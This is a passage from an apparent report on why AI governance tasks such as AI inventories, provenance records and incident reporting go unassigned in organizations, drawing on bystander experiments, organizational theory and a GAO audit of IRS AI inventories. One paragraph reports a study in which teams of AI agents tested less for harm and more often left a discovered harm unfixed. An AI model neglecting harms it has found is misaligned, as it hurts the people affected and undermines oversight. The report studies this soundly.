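The game also has N other equilibria, in each of which exactly one team acts and the rest wait. Appointing an owner selects one of these. If everyone knows that IT will report the problem, the other teams have no reason to report it, and IT does because nobody else will. No threat of punishment is needed as long as IT gains more than it loses by reporting. If IT would lose more, perhaps because it has no spare staff or doesn't benefit from prompt claims, it will do nothing even when the job is its alone.

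### What happened in the laboratory

The model predicts that in larger groups, each member will volunteer less often and the group will more often end up with no volunteer. Experiments give some support to the first prediction and mostly contradict the second.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, had people play the game for money in groups of 2 to 12, over 20 rounds. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people play once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, for a benefit of 10 euros. When volunteering cost 5 euros, 31% volunteered in groups of three and between 20% and 23% in all the larger groups. Under the model, a group of 100 has about a one-half chance of having no volunteer, but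 in the experiment every group of 15 or more had at least one. Kopányi-Peuker ran only one group of about 100 at each cost, but at a volunteering rate of one fifth, a group that size is almost certain to include a volunteer.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, suggest why groups do better than the model predicts. They told people that one member of their group had missed out on a $10 bonus, and that another member could fix this by giving up $1 or $4. Between 15% and 36% volunteered at the first possible moment, although waiting would have let somebody else pay. The share depended on the cost and on whether the group would learn the donor's name. The model assumes that everyone is alike, but a large group will probably contain at least one of these immediate volunteers. Even at 15%, a random group of ten would include one about 80% of the time. But between 17%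 and 42% of people would not help even when nobody else could.

Many companies probably got their first list of AI tools because someone like this thought there should be one and started a spreadsheet. That person does the work without the duty or authority to do it, and no one is required to take over when they change jobs.

A volunteer may also come forward very late. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two-thirds of those, nobody did so until the last moments. The insurer's customers had no such deadline to rely on, so the wait could have been much longer.

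### Problems that everybody at work knows about

The best evidence from inside companies concerns "voice", an employee's willingness to raise a problem with management. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found in *The voice bystander effect* that the more widely employees know of a problem, the less willing each of them is to report it. They surveyed employees and managers at a Fortune 500 company, then ran two experiments to test whether shared knowledge caused the silence. According to Maryland Smith, the business school where two of the researchers worked, the survey covered 132 employees at an electronics company, and the experiments involved 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults. The result held after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good.

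Those controls matter because fear and futility are the usual explanations for silence at work. Even with a friendly manager who acts on every complaint, employees might not report a problem that the whole department can see. Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect is strongest where an employee's peers get on well with their managers, because those peers could easily raise the matter themselves. At the insurer, for example, the handlers might all leave it to the colleague who has lunch with the head of claims.

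However, the study measured whether each employee would speak and, like the bystander research, left open how likely it is that at least one person acts. If 20 people know about a problem and each is less willing to report it, management may still be more likely to hear of it than if only one person knew. The finding therefore doesn't justify telling fewer people about AI problems.

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, found that team size had no effect on willingness to volunteer. They hired more than 2,000 people through a German online labor market to rate comments for hate speech, then asked each team for a volunteer to do a second round. If anyone in the team volunteered, every member would receive an extra 90 cents. Between 51% and 55% of people volunteered in teams of 3, 30 and 300, and a second experiment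 with 2,733 people gave almost the same result.

When each worker's bonus depended only on their own work, 68% volunteered. Having colleagues who might do the job lowered that rate by about 15 percentage points, whether there were two colleagues or 299. If companies are similar, adding a second responsible person makes the most difference, and cutting a committee from twelve members to six would achieve little.

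Workers who expected somebody else to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what diffusion of responsibility would suggest. They may have been following what they saw as the norm, or those who were willing may have assumed others were too. Hillenbrand and colleagues think the effect of team size depended on the purpose of the task. When they told another set of workers that nobody would use the ratings, 72% volunteered in teams of 3 and 55% in teams of 30. When the ratings did have a use, the figures were 73% and 64%. With only 338 people across the four groups, a drop of 17 points isn't clearly different from one of 9, so this explanation is much less secure than the main result. It would fit the complaint that staff neglect registers they believe no one reads.

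### Workplaces that use AI

Few studies examine diffusion of responsibility in organizations that use AI, and none measures how often it leaves a task undone. The closest is *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which drew on interviews with product managers about generative AI. Some of the managers, usually those at larger, more specialized organizations, attributed their own inaction on responsible AI to a belief that other teams were handling it. One manager, after describing the number of teams involved before a launch, said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". This matches Darley and Latané's third reason almost exactly, but the evidence comes from people explaining their own behavior, which the students in the seizure experiment did poorly.

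*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI shared moral responsibility for an error, people shifted it towards the person rather than the AI. The effect was strong enough to counteract the usual tendency to excuse oneself. This should mildly reassure anyone who fears that staff will blame the software for errors. But a claims handler who would accept blame for a wrongly delayed payment may still not check the queue beforehand.

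The most direct test of a remedy used AI agents rather than human employees. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents and found that the teams behaved less safely. For example, they were less likely to fix a harm after discovering it. Making one agent the safety lead brought the team's safety back to the level of a single agent, and so did adding a group chat. A safety document alone did not, but combining it with a safety lead worked most reliably. Most of the gap between teams and single agents disappeared after controlling for whether they had tested for harm, found it and fixed it.

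The paper attributes the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility. The statistics show that teams did worse because they did less testing and fixing, but not why they did less. The agents may have lost track of who was doing what, which would also explain why a group chat helped. Software agents also don't have careers and managers to think about, as employees do. Still, a deployer would want to compare the two. Nearly every company in EY's September survey had a formal AI policy, and a policy is much closer to the safety document than to the safety lead.

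### From an emergency to a job

Unlike the bystanders in the original research, employees have job descriptions. These can end the diffusion of responsibility for the person who holds the job, but they also give everyone else a better reason to wait. A handler who believes that the risk function is watching the sorting tool is usually right to get on with the claims, because the risk function exists to do that work. The product managers' belief was mistaken only if no other team had taken on the work. In that case, the fault lies at least as much in how the company divided the work and what it rewards as in anyone's sense of duty.

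Employees, unlike the students, can talk to each other. Darley and Latané thought that communication might counteract diffusion. A handler can quickly find out whether anyone has called the vendor, and a manager can keep asking. Lasting relationships should also help, since Philpot and colleagues cite research showing that people more readily help members of their own group. Yet Hussain and colleagues found the bystander effect among employees who worked together and had a manager to tell, so these advantages evidently don't remove it.

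The claim that individuals do less about a problem when they know that others could deal with it therefore holds reasonably well in organizations. The claim that larger groups fail more often found little support in the laboratory or among online workers, and IANS found that companies of every size were about equally likely to have no single executive accountable for AI governance. The IANS comparison is only a rough check, because larger companies also have more money to spend on governance.

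A bigger difficulty is that an emergency needs one person to act once, while an AI inventory needs every department to report its tools and keep doing so. Suppose ten departments each have an independent 90% chance of sending in a complete return. At least one will almost certainly do so, but the chance that all ten do, which a complete inventory requires, is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 20 departments it falls to 12%. Adding departments therefore makes a complete inventory less likely, even if nobody's sense of responsibility weakens. Bergstrom and colleagues are optimistic that eager volunteers can solve the problem, but they make a similar exception for problems that need widespread participation.

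Recording provenance is like the inventory in this respect, since everyone who pastes AI text into a letter has to note its source. Overseeing a vendor is a mixed case. One careful reader of the release notes would have caught the insurer's model change, but somebody has to read them every month, including the many months when nothing important happens. The seizure experiment did not require this kind of sustained monitoring.

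Reporting an AI incident is the closest match to the original research, because a single report can be enough. But reporting was easier in the experiment than it is in many workplaces. Any student who left the room found an assistant at the end of the hall, ready to take over, while a claims handler who decides to speak up about the sorting tool may have nobody to tell.

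## How the division of labour leaves tasks unassigned

An organization full of conscientious people can still leave tasks undone because of how it divides the work, who learns what, and what it pays people for. A stronger sense of duty would not help a claims handler who has nobody to tell about a problem, or a contract manager who reads every release note but doesn't know how a new model could affect a claim. Some managers may also prefer a task to have no owner.

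### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described how the problem of many hands makes it hard to hold any one government official morally responsible for a decision. The usual responses were to blame whoever is in charge or everyone together, and Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether they could have done otherwise or acted from ignorance or compulsion.

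At the insurer, many people pass the first test but have an excuse under the second. The contract manager filed the release notes without knowing what they meant. IT kept the tool running, as it should. The handlers worked through their queue and could not switch the tool off.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts fewer of these excuses than most people would. Thompson rejects "someone else would have done it" because everyone involved could say it, which would leave no one responsible. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and executives can be responsible for a mistake if they knew that mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, a head of claims who buys a tool built on a rented model should expect the model to change at some point.

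Thompson argues that the harm may be larger than all the individual faults put together, even after everyone has received a fair share of blame. He therefore looks ahead and proposes appointing people to monitor the organization's structure and to change it or recommend changes. They should be independent and know the organization well, which is difficult because inside knowledge tends to come from friendly colleagues. In his view, this work requires new offices, not just extra duties in existing job descriptions, though he admits that this responds to the problem of many hands by adding more people.

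This is a moral argument about blame, and having many contributors doesn't by itself leave a task undone, since cars get their brakes fitted even though thousands of people help make them. But the problem can leave a task unassigned even after a failure. Thompson criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks for choosing not to assign individual blame, partly because this made its report less useful to later decision makers. If the insurer's review concluded only that "communication broke down", the insurer might never discover that reading the release notes was nobody's job.

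### Careful division, careless joining

In 1967, the management scholars Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch described a tension between differentiation and integration. Differentiation means that departments develop their own goals, skills and habits to suit their part of the work. Integration means getting the parts to work together. Thinkers50's *The Pendulum Stops Here* explains that the difficulty is to achieve integration without losing the local competence that comes from differentiation.

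The insurer's procurement staff are good at judging price and terms before the company signs a contract, and its claims department is good at getting claims paid. Neither had learned to watch for changes like the model swap, which came after the signing and looked like an ordinary software update. Making the two departments more alike would probably make both worse at their jobs. Thinkers50 instead recommends standardizing how teams connect, for example how they negotiate commitments. Here that could simply mean requiring procurement to forward every vendor notice to a particular person in claims within two days.

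Such a rule takes little effort to adopt, but *Coordination neglect* (Heath and Staudenmayer, 2000) suggests that a company may still lack one because of people's everyday theories of how to organize. People show "partition focus", thinking harder about dividing a task than about combining the parts. They also show "component focus", concentrating on single parts of a connected whole and often investing in highly specialized ones. An insurer with this habit might hire an excellent AI security specialist and an excellent privacy lawyer without deciding when the two should talk.

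When people do try to coordinate their work, they communicate too little. Heath and Staudenmayer attribute this partly to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something you know. The problem is worse between specialists in different fields, who need someone to translate. For example, an engineer would see "upgraded base model" as a reason to test everything again, while a contract manager may see it as a free improvement.

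Tasks may also go unassigned because of how people choose to divide work. *Object Salience in the Division of Labor* (Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien, 2016) reports experiments on assembly tasks that examined a tendency to divide unfamiliar work by object rather than by activity. A company new to AI might likewise divide the work by tool, giving the sorting tool to claims and the recruitment tool to HR. Every tool would then have an owner, but keeping the inventory and handling incidents would not, because these activities cut across all the tools. Assembling an object is very different from governing AI, but the same tendency would explain why a company could have an owner for each system and no complete list of its systems.

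### What specialization hides

Specialization also determines who knows what. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. She traced the disaster partly to knowledge scattered across separate groups within the organization. She called this "structural secrecy", and it can happen without anyone hiding anything. As Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes the idea, the division of labor and the barriers between groups kept anyone from putting all the information together.

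At the insurer, procurement has the release notes, claims has the figures for the fraud queue, and customer service has the complaints. None of these is alarming alone, because software updates, growing queues and complaints are all common. Somebody who saw all three in the same week would probably suspect the new model. If the insurer named an owner in claims but changed nothing else, that person would still see only the queue figures.

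Missing information only partly explains the Challenger disaster, because managers at the company that built the boosters had heard a warning and could have stopped the launch. Hours before liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the company's engineers warned that cold could affect the rubber seals and advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Earlier flights had survived damage to the seals, and Vaughan argues that each one made the damage look more acceptable, a process called the normalization of deviance. A longer fraud queue could come to seem normal in the same way, which is a reason to get the information to an owner early, along with the figures from before the change.

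### Silos in companies that use AI

For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues held hour-long interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. The interviewees worked in fields including cybersecurity, data analysis, marketing and customer support, and their employers ranged in size from at most 50 people to more than 100,000. Ten described departments that worked in isolation or communicated poorly, and ten saw a need for clearer lines of responsibility. Compliance teams often had little connection with operations, which limited their power to enforce anything.

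Some departments thought another department should be responsible for their AI compliance, especially the paperwork. Interviewees also disagreed about who is accountable for an AI system. Some were certain that it was the provider, while others thought accountability was unclear because so many companies contribute to a system. People in nontechnical jobs tended to assign accountability to outside providers or to compliance staff.

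The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional networks, and seven of them worked for companies that sell software as a service. Ten out of 15 is therefore not an estimate of how common silos are. In the interviews, people said they avoided the work because it distracted their department from its main goals.

The other study, *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, by researchers at Stanford and the luxury group LVMH, followed one multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units from June 2024 to May 2025. It drew on interviews, written answers and internal documents. The multinational had an AI charter that formally applied to every unit, but in 2024 it was still developing ways to check whether they followed it. The influence of the central guidance depended heavily on personal relationships and local enthusiasts.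 The missing escalation routes and unshared lessons mentioned earlier were found at this company.

Practice appeared more consistent where the company had specified who should document, review or monitor a system. This is some evidence for naming owners, though better-run units may have been more likely to define the roles. The paper doesn't state how many people took part, and it covers only AI that the company developed itself. The group had helped build more than half of the systems, so it presumably knew more about them than it would about a tool that one unit had bought.

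### Pay that draws effort away from records

A handler may know exactly what to record and whose job it is to record it, and still not do so if the company rewards something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain this with a model of an employee who has several tasks. Their first example is a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

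In the model, the employer can measure only some tasks. All tasks are equally tiring, so only the total amount of work matters to the employee. The employee is content to do a certain amount for a fixed wage and will divide it however the employer asks, but any work beyond that amount requires extra pay.

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer is content to work 40 hours a week, and working T hours imposes a burden on the handler equivalent to 2(T − 40)² dollars. An hour spent on claims is worth $50 to the insurer. Keeping good records of which version of the AI tool sorted each claim and where the text in each letter came from takes four hours a week. Each of those hours is worth $200 to the insurer, because reconstructing the history after a failure would be expensive. Any further hours on records are worth nothing.

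On a fixed wage, the handler works 40 hours and has no reason to prefer one task to the other. The insurer asks for 36 hours on claims and four on records, which together are worth 36 × $50 + 4 × $200 = $2,600.

The insurer then adds a bonus for claims processed, worth $20 an hour. An hour on claims now pays $20 more than an hour on records and is no more tiring, so the handler stops keeping records. The handler also works longer, until the burden of an extra hour, 4(T − 40), equals the $20 bonus, which gives T = 45.

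| Pay | Hours on claims | Hours on records | Value of the work | Burden on the handler | Value minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 36 | 4 | $2,600 | $0 | $2,600 |
| $20 bonus | 45 | 0 | $2,250 | $50 | $2,200 |
| $50 bonus | 52.5 | 0 | $2,625 | $312.50 | $2,312.50 |

The table leaves out wages and bonuses because they only move money between the insurer and the handler. With the $20 bonus, the handler processes 25% more claims, so the figure the insurer tracks improves, but the total value falls. A bigger bonus doesn't solve the problem, because even the best one, $50, is worse than paying no bonus.

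The result depends on how valuable the records are. If they were worth less than about $128 an hour, the insurer would do better to pay the $50 bonus and let them lapse. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured work. Few companies would consider a job worthless without its AI records, though they might once a regulator or a court asks for them.

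Instead of scrapping the bonus, an employer can divide the tasks differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, it should give hard-to-measure tasks to one person and easy-to-measure ones to another, and tie the second person's pay more strongly to results. They also find that only one person should be responsible for each task, because of the cost of risk rather than diffusion of responsibility. Anyone whose pay depends on an imperfect measure bears some risk, and the employer has to compensate them for it, so making two people responsible means paying for that risk twice.

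This supports giving the AI inventory to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on claims. Reassigning the task works less well for provenance, because only the person who writes a letter knows which sentences came from a chatbot. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that employers can't always separate tasks, and that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed". They also point out that restrictions can substitute for rewards. For example, the insurer's software could block a letter until the handler fills in the source, though a hurried handler might type anything to get past the screen.

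The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from other kinds of work. For example, electronics firms were more likely to use their own sales staff instead of outside agents where individual sales were hard to measure. McCormack and colleagues' evidence is closer to AI governance. Of their 15 interviewees, 11 reported trouble keeping documentation up to date, which people saw as laborious administration they did not want to do. The companies in EY's survey that bypassed governance to deploy faster may have had a similar problem, since a launch date is easier to measure than a careful review.

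Rewarding compliance directly can also go wrong. Interviewees told McCormack and colleagues that company bonuses often depended on goals such as getting a system certified. This gave staff a reason to do the minimum, or even to lie. The audits mainly checked whether documents existed, which was easier to see than whether they were any good.

### Leaving a task unassigned on purpose

Some managers may notice the gap and leave it, although the explanations so far have assumed that they would fill it. An owner needs staff and money, which have to come out of somebody's budget. An owner also creates a record of what the company knew and gives everyone someone to blame, so a manager who might become the owner has a reason to keep the responsibility vague.

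In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people pass on decisions to escape blame. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split of five points each or an unfair one that gave A and B nine points each and the other two players one each. A could also hand the decision to B, who then had to make it. In some sessions, one of the two players other than A and B could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

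When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, the other players punished mainly B and almost never A. A's seem to have anticipated this, because they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible. About 40% of the B's chose the unfair split, so delegating earned A an average of 6.6 points before any punishment, compared with five for choosing the fair split. In a version with ten rounds, the other players did not learn to punish A more, and A's delegated more over time.

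The experiment is good evidence that delegation can shift blame, but it doesn't show that managers leave tasks unassigned. The players who avoided blame gave the decision to somebody else. In a company, the equivalent is a senior team that makes the head of claims responsible for the sorting tool without giving them any say over the vendor's contract. In another version of the experiment, A could leave the decision to the roll of a die, which is a little closer to having no owner. This shifted some of the blame, but less than handing the decision to a person did. A manager who only wanted protection from blame might therefore do better to appoint a powerless owner than nobody.

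The tasks might still stay vacant for two reasons. First, B could not refuse the decision, but a department head often can, and some of the departments that McCormack and colleagues heard about were trying to. If everyone with enough seniority declines, the task stays unassigned. Second, the players could see exactly who had decided what, while outsiders usually can't see who chose not to appoint an owner, so leaving ownership vague may protect a manager better in a company than in the laboratory.

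A deliberate gap is hard to tell from an accidental one because both look the same on an organization chart. One test would be to tell the executives concerned about the gap and offer them the money to fill it. An accidental gap should then close fairly quickly. If the gap is still there a year later, or the job has gone to somebody junior with no power to make decisions, blame avoidance becomes a better explanation. Neither of the 2025 studies tried this. The departments that refused the paperwork said it distracted them from their main goals, which fits the multitask model at least as well as it fits blame avoidance.

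### What naming an owner can fix

These causes can all operate in the same company, and they call for different remedies. Naming an owner directly addresses diffusion of responsibility, because everyone then knows whose job it is. It helps less with missing information, because the vendor's emails still go to someone else. It may do very little about pay incentives. Even a dedicated inventory owner depends on returns from departments that earn nothing by sending them, and an owner who also has a target for fast processing will have the same incentive as the handler in the example.

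| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy it implies | Effect of naming an owner and changing nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | People know about the problem and wait for each other | Name one person and tell everyone | Large |
| Many hands | After a failure, everyone involved has a partial excuse | Appoint someone independent to monitor how the parts fit together | Moderate: there is someone to ask, but perhaps not someone who could have prevented the harm |
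| Coordination neglect | Departments do their own work well, and problems arise between them | Set rules for handovers and find people who can translate between specialists | Moderate, if the job includes the handovers |
| Structural secrecy | Each department holds a harmless-looking piece of the evidence | Send release notes, complaints and performance figures to the same person | Small |
| Multitask incentives | Measured work improves while records lapse, even when everyone knows whose job they are | Weaken the competing bonus, separate the tasks or build recording into the software | Small |
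| Blame avoidance | The gap survives after someone points it out, or a powerless person gets the job | Make senior executives answer for whom they appoint and what power and budget that person has | Possibly harmful: the owner may serve as a scapegoat |

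## The AI inventory

An AI inventory can be as simple as a spreadsheet. The law requires US federal agencies to keep one, but they still leave out AI they already use. An audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, shows in unusual detail how this happens. Banks have listed their models for much longer, under guidance that states more clearly who is responsible for the list.

### What to count

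An organization can list models, systems, use cases or agents, and the total depends heavily on which it lists. Suppose the insurer's sorting tool and a writing assistant run on the same rented language model. The sorting tool handles home claims and motor claims. Claims handlers use the assistant to draft letters, and HR uses it to draft job advertisements. Forty handlers have also each set up an agent in the assistant to collect the documents for a claim.

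| Unit | What the insurer would list | Total | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The rented language model | 1 | Someone in IT |
| System | The sorting tool and the writing assistant | 2 | A system owner in claims or IT |
| Use case | Sorting home claims, sorting motor claims, drafting letters, drafting job advertisements, collecting documents | 5 | The managers of home claims, motor claims and HR |
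| Agent | One agent for each handler | 40 | The handlers themselves |

A deployer's AI inventory is probably best organized by use case, because the possible harm depends on what people do with the AI, and each use has a business manager who could stop it. Each entry also has to name the system and the model, or nobody could find every affected use when the vendor changes the model. Separate entries for identical agents would add little, unless some of the people running them have allowed theirs to send emails or approve payments.

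Even when an organization has defined "use case", people can disagree about what counts as one. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, disputed how the IRS had applied its own definition to two inventory entries. One entry covered a tool that the IRS had built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units had since adopted it to look for taxpayers who might not be complying with the law. The IRS kept a single entry because all three uses had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because the start dates, risks and benefits could differ, and one use might need stricter controls than another.

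The other disputed entry combined a program that translates old code with a chatbot that answers questions about the code. The IRS called the pair one "scenario", although the project team confirmed that the tools work independently. GAO has the better case on the audit tool, since a single entry can hide that several units are responsible for the tool's results. Listing the coding tools separately matters less for ownership because the same team seems to run both.

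The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the US. Under its model risk guidance (OCC, 2011), a bank should list a variation of a model separately if the variation needs its own validation, and cross-reference the other versions. A deployer could similarly split an inventory entry whenever a use needs its own risk assessment or a different manager could switch it off.

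### What an entry needs and when to update it

The fields below combine those the IRS collects with those the OCC suggested for banks. The permanent identifier and the vendor's model version are additions that would help a deployer.

| Field | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Permanent identifier and name | People can follow the entry after someone renames the tool |
| Purpose and expected benefit | Managers can weigh the benefit against the risk and spot duplicates |
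| Named owner | Everyone knows whom to ask |
| Departments that develop and use it | No department's part in the results stays hidden |
| Vendor, product, underlying model and version | One search finds every use that a vendor's change affects |
| Data used, including personal data | Privacy staff can check that the use is lawful |
| Outputs and what people do with them | A reviewer can judge who might suffer from an error |
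| Restrictions, known problems and exceptions to policy | Users learn what to avoid |
| Status and start date | The organization can schedule reviews |
| Dates of the last and next checks | An overdue check is easy to see |

IRS policy requires the owner of an AI use case to add it to the inventory as soon as a business unit commits resources, and to document the model and its data before it goes into operation. The owner must then check the entry at least once a year and update it when the name, purpose, status, risks or benefits change.

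A deployer that buys most of its AI also needs to update an inventory entry when the vendor changes the model or switches on an AI feature, another department starts using the tool, the owner leaves, or something goes wrong. A yearly check would have been far too slow for the insurer, whose fraud queue grew within a month. But a model change will prompt an update only if the vendor's notice reaches the person who updates the entry.

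### What the IRS listed

The IRS listed 10 AI use cases in August 2022, when it first had to report them publicly, and 126 active ones in June 2025. They included chatbots for taxpayers, tools that pick returns for audit and software that flags possible fraud. About 60% were still in development. Around 80% involved a contractor or a commercial product, so this report treats the IRS as mostly a deployer.

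Part of the growth came from new AI and part from the IRS finding AI it already had. According to GAO, work on 43 of the use cases began before August 2022, but the IRS did not list them until 2023 or later. It listed another 27 several months after work on them began, and 11 after one to two years or longer. The IRS started work on a tool to spot insider threats in November 2022 and listed it in June 2025. Officials said the requirements kept changing and took time to explain to staff. Government-wide rules told agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

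GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries, probably a little under half of the list, since it checked some paused and retired entries as well as the 126 active ones. More than a quarter of the use cases had no stated benefit, nearly 10% lacked a status or stage of development, and at least 10% left out an involved business unit. Benefits were missing partly because the form had a single box for purpose and benefit, which the White House budget office has since split in two. Leaving out a business unit is more serious because it can hide one of the people who should be accountable for the tool.

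An AI governance team, which the IRS set up in 2024, manages the inventory. It used to review entries for quality, often by meeting with a use case's owner to understand what the tool did. The team lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors in the cuts of early 2025 and suspended the reviews. By May it was accepting entries that gave only a name, a business unit and a contact.

Officials told GAO that they preferred a partial entry to none, which seems right for a team that small. But accepting partial entries meant that the people who kept the list could no longer tell whether it was accurate. The team still had the duty to keep it, but not the resources that the test of ownership requires. Departures elsewhere made the list even harder to check, because the remaining staff did not always know whether a former colleague's project was active, paused or cancelled.

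### What the IRS missed

All the missing tools GAO identified came from contractors. The IRS uses a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. Officials said they had not known that the service used AI. After GAO recommended in June 2025 that the IRS include such AI in its inventory, the agency started adding two entries for ID.me.

The IRS's Criminal Investigation unit had several AI tools that gather information online to help build criminal cases. Its officials knew about the AI but said the White House's 2024 rules were unclear on commercial tools. They also said they might have left out some uses to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to submit seven more use cases under the clearer rules of 2025. GAO suggested putting a brief description of each sensitive tool in the main inventory and the details in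 a separate, restricted one.

IRS policy required staff to list all AI, but neither the policy nor the agency's requests and presentations to staff specified that this included contracted tools. The officials responsible for the missing tools told GAO that they knew about the governance process but not that it applied to them.

Procurement was in a good position to find such tools, but as of May 2025 it had not reviewed the agency's existing contracts for AI, leaving thousands of documents unexamined. Procurement officials said a contract usually describes the result the IRS wants, so a search for "AI" could easily miss a tool. But an official who had tried keyword searches thought they could work. Procurement had not asked the AI governance team to suggest better search terms or help sort through the results. It also had contract software with an AI feature for searching full documents,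 which the IRS had listed in its inventory, but had no plans to use it to find AI in contracts.

| Who | What they knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance team | The reporting rules and every submitted entry | Which tools nobody had submitted |
| Procurement | Which contracts the IRS had | Which of them involved AI |
| Officials dealing with ID.me | What service the IRS was buying | That the service used AI |
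| Criminal Investigation | That its tools used AI | That the rules clearly covered commercial tools |

### Which explanations fit the IRS

The ID.me case fits structural secrecy, where the division of work keeps anyone from seeing how all the parts fit together. People were already responsible for the contract, so naming an owner would have changed little, but they needed someone to tell them how the service worked. At Criminal Investigation, the information existed, but unclear rules and a wish for secrecy kept it out of the inventory. That omission may have been partly deliberate, but nothing suggests it was meant to avoid blame.

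Procurement looks more like a case of coordination neglect. Nobody had arranged for the office that had the contracts to search them together with the office that had the expertise to recognize AI in them. The duty to list AI was already years old when procurement lost more than 40% of its staff in May and June 2025, so the cuts would have made a review harder but cannot explain why none had happened earlier.

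Staff cuts explain why the quality reviews stopped, without any need for theories about diffusion or coordination. Incentives probably also mattered. The IRS checked entries more carefully when a White House deadline was close, as the multitask model would predict for records that count only on certain dates. Officials also said the agency's approach to oversight had always prioritized innovation and speed.

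The audit is weak evidence for or against diffusion of responsibility. No one told GAO that they had left an entry to a colleague, but GAO was not looking for this, and people are bad at noticing it in themselves, as the seizure experiment showed.

Several IRS bodies had overseen individual use cases, but none was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. In March 2025, the IRS suspended two of the central reviewers. A new policy in February 2026 restored central review for the uses with the greatest impact and explained when the rules cover third-party AI. The IRS also agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify every existing contract involving AI. If the gaps were accidental, most should close fairly soon now that the agency knows about them, provided it has the staff to do the work.

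### From 710 federal entries to 3,611

A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two listed uses the agencies later decided were not AI.

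*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the government's combined public inventories, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The 2023 total is well below the 1,200 uses GAO counted for 2022. Agencies are unlikely to have dropped hundreds of uses during a boom in AI, so the two totals presumably cover different things. The fivefold rise since 2023 is therefore a poor measure of growth in the government's use of AI.

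Agencies answered 10 questions about each use in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. In 2025 they no longer had to report whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. Common commercial products also moved to a separate file, where each agency reports whether it uses them for tasks such as summarizing long documents. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the file has no questions about who oversees Copilot or what data employees give it. The inventory therefore has the least information about the AI that probably has the most users in the civil service.

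Das and colleagues also had trouble telling which entries described the same AI from year to year. The 2024 file had no identifiers, and 704 of the 2025 entries lacked one. They compared titles, descriptions and bureaus, partly by hand, and linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025. They could follow only 150 through all three years, though they may have missed uses that an agency renamed or merged.

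In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the linked entries as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025, 44 of these fell outside the new "high-impact" category, so agencies no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. The rules required no explanation for 28 of the 44, and 18 had none. The rest went into an intermediate category that required a written reason, but the Justice Department gave the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in that category. One tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending appeared twice in 2025, classified as high-impact by the Office of Justice Programs but not by the Federal Bureau of Prisons.

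Each new release also replaced the old answers. Among linked entries where agencies had to report in both years whether they used personally identifiable information, 102 gained an answer and 90 lost one. The Justice Department accounted for 100 of the gains and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 76 of the losses. In 2024, for example, Veterans Affairs described the medical and demographic data used to score patients' care needs, but it left the same questions blank in 2025. The department finished most of its risk-management answers after an April 2026 deadline, so some of the missing answers may have been late.

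Changes this uniform across a department suggest that the answers depended less on each system's owner than on whoever compiled the department's submission. This is an inference from public files, and nobody has interviewed the compilers, but it is still a reason to require system owners to sign off on their own entries. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a log of changes, a stated reason for every reclassification, and labels that distinguish a missing answer from one that is late or not required. A company could adopt most of these measures cheaply.

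### A first list in 2026, and other countries' lists

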